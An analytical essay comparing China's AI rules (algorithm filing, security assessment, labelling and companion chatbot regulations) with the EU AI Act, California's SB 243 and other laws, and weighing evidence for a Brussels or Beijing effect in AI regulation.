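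Only the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass mark are in the main text of the standard. The refusal rates, the size of the question bank and the checks on filtered data are in an appendix "for reference". How strictly officials apply any of these figures is unclear. CSET doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify what companies send them.

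### What the public entries show

The CAC publishes almost none of this. An entry in the algorithm registry gives the name and category of the algorithm, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number. The rest, including the test results, stays with the regulator. Pi and colleagues found no searchable website, only Word documents that the CAC releases in batches.

The lists are still useful for studying the industry. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in November 2025, and 76 percent of them had filed only one. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis by the consultancy Trivium China of 3,739 generative AI entries from April 2025, linked about 22 percent to the state and 0.5 percent to foreign companies. DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before its model attracted worldwide attention. But the entries don't show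 how well a model did in its tests, and the lists contain only successful applications, so the rejection rate is unknown.

Britain's register has almost the opposite design. It covers algorithms that public bodies use, and its entries are much longer and searchable, but no regulator checks them. Pi and colleagues give the example of a police tool for predicting domestic abuse. The police published its entry in 2022, listing 46 risk factors and promising an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 they had still not added the assessment and had put the tool on hold.

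### The AI Act, duty by duty

Under the AI Act, a general chatbot needs no filing number or official test before launch. Its provider must tell users they are dealing with a machine and mark its output, and the developer of the underlying model has separate duties. The Act's registration and testing duties apply to high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties by 16 months for the listed high-risk uses and by a year for AI in regulated products.

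| Duty | Who checks | When | Main harms | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI filing | Provincial CAC, then central CAC | Before launch, in practice | Unlawful content, threats to public order | Basic details and number |
| EU: database (Articles 49 and 71) | Nobody approves entries in advance | Before sale, from December 2027 | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Purpose, inputs and operating logic; police and border entries are closed |
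| China: security assessment | Provider, then CAC | Before launch; provider repeats it after major updates | The standard's 31 risks | No results |
| EU: conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider or an independent body | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Declaration of conformity, for most listed uses |
| EU: general-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55) | The Commission's AI Office | From release, since August 2025 | Copyright infringement, large-scale risks | Summary of training data |
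| China: labelling measures | CAC and other agencies, with help from platforms and app stores | On creation and posting, since September 2025 | Deception | The labels |
| EU: labelling (Article 50) | Mainly national authorities | On creation or publication, since August 2026 | Deception | The labels |

The two registers will cover different systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to enter it in the EU database, but the same software needs no generative AI filing in China if it generates nothing for the public. A public chatbot needs a filing in China but will not have to be entered in the EU database.

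Conformity assessment is closer to China's security assessment, because in both the provider tests its own system against technical requirements. The main difference is that, for most of the listed high-risk uses, an EU provider can sign a declaration and start selling without any official having looked at the results. An independent body must take part for some biometric systems and many regulated products. The Act also sets no general pass marks and requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, whereas the Chinese standard requires 90 percent.

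China has no separate duties for general-purpose models and deals with them through the same filing. In the EU, Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, but can release the model without waiting for an answer.

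The two systems therefore cover different models. In China, even a small, weak chatbot needs a number if the public can use it, but a powerful model that a company uses only internally does not. The EU's extra duties depend mainly on a model's capabilities, with computing power used as a proxy. The EU's systemic risks also include help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model, which are not among the 31 risks in the Chinese standard.

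China and the EU also both require information about training data, but the dates make it unlikely that China borrowed this requirement from the Act. The CAC's April 2023 draft required providers to describe the source, scale and type of their data on request. The European Parliament voted to require a public summary of copyrighted training data two months later. The final Chinese measures still require providers to explain their training data to inspectors, but companies don't have to publish the information.

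The two systems are most alike in their labelling rules. China's labelling measures and the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory standard, both took effect on 1 September 2025. They require explicit labels that people can see or hear and implicit ones in a file's metadata. Article 50 of the AI Act similarly requires providers to add machine-readable marks and those who use the system to visibly disclose deepfakes. It has applied since August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus gave providers of existing systems a few more months to add the marks.

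China's measures go further by requiring platforms to check uploaded files for metadata and warn users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. Providers must also submit information about their labels when they file. A user can ask for a file without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

This similarity is not good evidence that China copied the EU, because the deep synthesis rules combined technical marks with visible labels before the EU added machine-readable marking to its Act. There is also no evidence that EU legislators copied the combination from China. Technology companies were developing watermarks and metadata standards during the same years, and both sides could have drawn on that work.

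## 2023 to 2026: later borrowing and the evidence for a Chinese export model

The AI Act is more likely to influence a future Chinese statute than to influence another CAC rule, because the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, can pass a general AI law and the CAC cannot. The government has been planning such a law since 2023. Meanwhile, the CAC has kept writing rules for specific AI applications, and its newest set, on companion chatbots, has more in common with laws in California and New York than with the AI Act.

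### A national AI law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council said it would begin preparing a draft AI law that year for the NPC. According to Sheehan, Chinese scholars expected a horizontal law that would build on the CAC's rules. Sheehan thought the law could matter as much as the AI Act.

More than three years later, China still has no such law. The NPC's Standing Committee, which legislates between the annual sessions, listed it only for preliminary review in its 2025 work plan, according to BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*. CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) describes a narrower measure that the committee was due to consider that October, an amendment adding AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law.

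MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised to "step up research" on AI legislation. He also said the legislature planned to complete laws on public-interest litigation and cross-border corruption that year. It passed both on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), while the AI law was still only a plan.

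The State Council seems to want a law sooner. Its 2026 agenda calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported the same intention on 4 November in *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), and noted that the country still had no national AI law.

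Some Chinese scholars defend the delay. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University argue for regulating individual sectors first and passing a comprehensive law "once the necessary conditions are in place". They think comprehensive laws tend to be too general for industries with very different risks. The AI Act is the obvious example of the kind of law they would postpone, though they do not mention the EU.

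Zhi and Dai also want to move the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment into higher-level legislation. This would build the national law around tools China already has, and could give filing a firmer legal basis, since the NPC could openly turn it into a licence.

The two professors are not drafting the law, so their views are weak evidence of what it will contain. Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the NPC's Legislative Affairs Commission, is closer to the process. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes an article in which Wang sets out new priorities but largely keeps to earlier policy. If the legislature follows Wang's approach, it is unlikely to adopt the AI Act's entire structure.

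China could still borrow parts of the AI Act. Risk tiers alone would be weak evidence of borrowing, because Chinese data law has used categories and grades since 2021. A list of high-risk uses that matched the AI Act's, including hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, would be much stronger evidence. So would a distinction between providers and deployers that gave each the same duties as the AI Act does.

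### Companion chatbots and California's law

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend, partner or relative, and some users become deeply attached to them. The CAC published draft rules for these services on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The final rules took effect on 15 July, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026).

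The rules have roots in both China and the United States. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026), Singer and Sheehan point to China's long campaign against internet and video game addiction, which includes strict limits on how long minors may play. They also report that Chinese policy discussions often cite a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.ai. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body added dependence on human-like AI to its list of risks.

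A month later California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Singer and Sheehan compared it with the Chinese draft and found several common features, including reminders to take a break and referrals to suicide prevention services. They wrote that the similarities "might not be a coincidence", because Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt parts they find useful.

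Their comparison predates the final Chinese text. The table compares the CAC's draft (2025), the final rules, and the text of SB 243 in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated the final rules in full into Japanese.

| Subject | Chinese draft | Final Chinese rules | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | After two hours, remind any user to pause | Every two hours, remind any user to watch the time | At least every three hours, remind known minors to take a break |
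| Suicide and self-harm | Comfort the user and offer professional help; in extreme cases a human takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Comfort the user; in extreme cases provide help and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline |
| Training on conversations | Only with the user's separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information | No rule |
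| Minors | Guardian must consent to emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian must consent to other human-like services for under-14s | Measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions |
| Excluded services | None listed | Customer service, work assistants, education, research and similar, without continuing emotional interaction | Bots used only for customer service, productivity, internal research and similar; some game bots and voice assistants |
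| Penalties | No fines of their own | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The break reminder survived, but it is weaker evidence of borrowing than it appears. Singer and Sheehan contrast China's two-hour interval with California's three-hour one without mentioning that California requires the reminder only for users the company knows to be minors. New York's law requires a notice every three hours for all users, according to Xin's *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (2026), a Chinese comparison of the draft with the two American laws. But that notice only tells users that they are not talking to a human. China had already regulated time spent online through its limits on gaming, so the CAC had a domestic model for a timed reminder.

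Some summaries also leave it unclear who must receive the Chinese reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. The full text of the rules puts it in a separate sentence about continuous use and does not limit it to those users.

China's final provisions on suicide differ more from California's SB 243 than the draft's did. The draft required providers to offer ways of getting professional help, which was close to California's requirement to refer users to a hotline. The final text replaces this with vaguer "necessary measures" such as assistance. The CAC also dropped the requirement that a human take over the conversation, which Singer and Sheehan had called logistically complicated. They cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's worry that a stranger suddenly joining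 a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final text keeps the duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact, which SB 243 does not include.

The final rules came closer to California's in scope. The draft covered any service that simulated human personality and interacted emotionally with users, which could have included almost every chatbot. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write Chinese technical standards, proposed a narrower test that would apply the rules to a conversation if it met any two of three criteria: the system is actively recognising emotions, the results affect its answers, and it shows a "structured empathetic style".

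The CAC instead limited the final text to "continuing" emotional interaction and added a list of exclusions. California's SB 243 similarly covers bots that can sustain a relationship across several conversations, and excludes customer service, productivity tools and internal research. Neither the limit nor the list was in the CAC's December draft, so the CAC may have looked at SB 243 again while revising the draft. But these are also the first exclusions a Chinese company would ask for, and Singer and Sheehan had doubted, for purely domestic reasons, that the CAC would burden every chatbot. They had also expected the CAC to soften the consent rule for training data, because almost all Chinese AI companies train on their users' conversations.

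Xin argues that American law treats users as rational individuals and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while Chinese law treats them as vulnerable people with families and social ties. China's final rules fit this contrast less well, because the CAC removed some provisions that supported it, including a ban on imitating the relatives of elderly users. But the contrast still holds for addiction. California's bill originally restricted rewards that encourage minors to keep using a chatbot, and Xin reports that legislators deleted this restriction after objections from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. China's final rules prohibit flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer.

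The two laws differ most in enforcement. SB 243 relies heavily on lawsuits by injured users, although companies must also publish their suicide protocol and, from July 2027, report to a state office every year. In China, a provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC when it launches a service, and again if it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must also file its algorithms, and app stores must check both the assessment and the filing. The CAC took these requirements from its own earlier rules.

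It is therefore plausible that the Chinese draft borrowed its scope from California, and possible that it borrowed the reminder, but neither is proven. The CAC had time to read SB 243, which had been public as a bill since January 2025 and became law ten weeks before the Chinese draft. Singer and Sheehan describe a general habit of following American law, but they don't name a drafter or document that connects it to these rules. The influence of the Character.ai case is better documented. It helped put the subject on China's agenda before California's governor signed SB 243.

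### Foreign laws and the limits of the Brussels effect

A Beijing effect could come through foreign laws, Chinese products or international standards. The EU's record is a useful comparison for foreign laws, because the EU wanted other countries to follow the AI Act and had a successful precedent in the GDPR.

Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists the conditions the legal scholar Anu Bradford identified for a Brussels effect. Companies must want to enter the market, and the regulator must be able to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and demand for the product must not depend much on how strictly it is regulated. Finally, companies must find it impractical to make a separate version for other countries. When all these conditions hold, companies tend to follow EU rules everywhere, and may then lobby their own governments to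 adopt them.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, whom Almada cites, argued in 2022 that parts of the AI market met the conditions. Almada expected a weaker effect than the GDPR's. Many countries lack the expertise to apply the Act's more technical provisions, and companies that find it burdensome may lobby against laws that copy it or sell a different product in Europe. Governments may also want their own law for reasons of digital sovereignty.

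The early evidence supports Almada's argument. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that few countries were following the Act. Peru had passed two AI laws that echoed it, and Brazil's Senate had approved a bill with similar risk categories, though lobbying had weakened some of its provisions. Canada's bill had stalled. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand had chosen lighter approaches. Norway was adopting the Act itself, but largely because it belongs to the EU's single market by treaty. Almada also cites Colorado, whose AI law American lawyers have described as influenced by the EU.

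Bologa's survey describes the position in about 2025, so it cannot show what happened to these bills afterwards. It does suggest that a large market and a detailed text are not enough for other countries to copy a law. Part of the reason is cost, since the EU AI Act requires companies to do much of their testing and paperwork before they sell anything. China's filing system also imposes its requirements before launch, so companies elsewhere would probably object to it for the same reason.

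South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, shows why a similar procedure is poor evidence of Chinese influence. According to Bologa, the law requires developers of "high-impact" systems to file a risk review with the science ministry. The duty is a little like Chinese filing, but it depends on a system's impact, as the EU AI Act's duties do, and has no connection with public opinion or social mobilisation. Bologa also traces the law's language of risk and transparency to the EU. However, neither Bologa nor Almada was looking for copies of Chinese rules, so their work is much stronger evidence on the limits of the Brussels effect than on whether a Beijing effect exists in legislation.

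### Chinese products abroad

Bradford's mechanism works less well for China. China has a large market and strict rules, and Singer and Sheehan think its AI companies may face the heaviest compliance burden in the world. But few foreign companies take part in that market, as their tiny share of the registry's generative AI entries shows, so hardly any foreign developers are adapting their products to Chinese rules and offering those versions at home. If the rules spread through products, it will have to be through those that Chinese companies offer abroad.

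Sheehan expected them to do so, and his examples included the safety features of self-driving cars in Europe and content controls on language models in Indonesia. The European example is doubtful, because cars sold in Europe have to meet European safety rules, and Chinese settings could matter only where those rules leave a choice. The Indonesian example is more plausible.

Chinese law does not generally require companies to keep these settings abroad, because the generative AI measures and the companion rules both apply to services for the public in China. A company that sells a companion app in Indonesia can leave out the two-hour reminder, which would take only a few lines of code. Latham & Watkins thinks the companion rules probably do not cover foreign providers, whereas the generative AI measures expressly do when those providers serve the Chinese public.

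The Chinese security standard tests a model's raw answers, which encourages companies to build content controls into the model itself, where they are harder to remove. A company that uses the same model at home and abroad may export the model's political restrictions simply because training a second one costs money. That would be a Beijing effect in products, even if no foreign government had adopted a Chinese rule. To show this effect, researchers would need to ask the domestic and foreign versions of a product the same questions and trace the shared refusals to Chinese requirements.

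### International bodies and China's motives

China has been more active in diplomacy since 2025. On 26 July that year, Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for the global governance of AI at a conference in Shanghai, three days after the United States published a plan for winning the AI race. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the Chinese plan as a short document of 13 points about sharing technology, reducing bias and setting common standards. The plan proposes that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, take a leading role in AI standards.

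Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator, believes the plan is meant to secure China a leading position. He also sees it as part of a long effort to give governments more control over technical rules, and less to the companies, researchers and civil groups that now help write them. His claim is about who should make the rules. The parts of the plan he describes do not include algorithm filing, the public opinion test or the CAC's content duties, so they are not evidence that China is promoting its domestic regulations.

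The same caution applies to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua reported that China's legislature ratified the organisation's founding agreement on 6 November 2026. Ratification shows that China is serious about the organisation, but the agreement is not a model law. The organisation would export Chinese rules if, for instance, it circulated a standard based on China's security assessment and member states wrote that standard into law.

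American politicians already suspected such ambitions in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called China's regulations a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival "write the rules of the road" for AI. Schumer was arguing for American legislation, and Sheehan cites his speech as an example of politicians using Chinese rules to advance their own plans.

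Sheehan's own view that leadership was only a "nice-to-have" for China rests partly on what the CAC chose to regulate. A government trying to lead the world on AI regulation would hardly have started with recommendation algorithms, which were not prominent in the international debate. The recommendation rules do not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and nobody outside China used the term "deep synthesis".

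Given the diplomacy of 2025 and 2026, "nice-to-have" is too weak a description of China's foreign policy on AI. That diplomacy does not undermine Sheehan's explanation of the three earlier rules, because the CAC had written them all before Li presented the plan. The companion rules also look like a response to problems at home, and one clause limits them to the public in China. Chinese scholars sometimes hope for a wider audience, however. *Precision Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services and Its Realization* (Dong and Wang, 2026) proposes drawing on foreign experience to improve the companion rules, so that the rules can offer the world a "Chinese solution".
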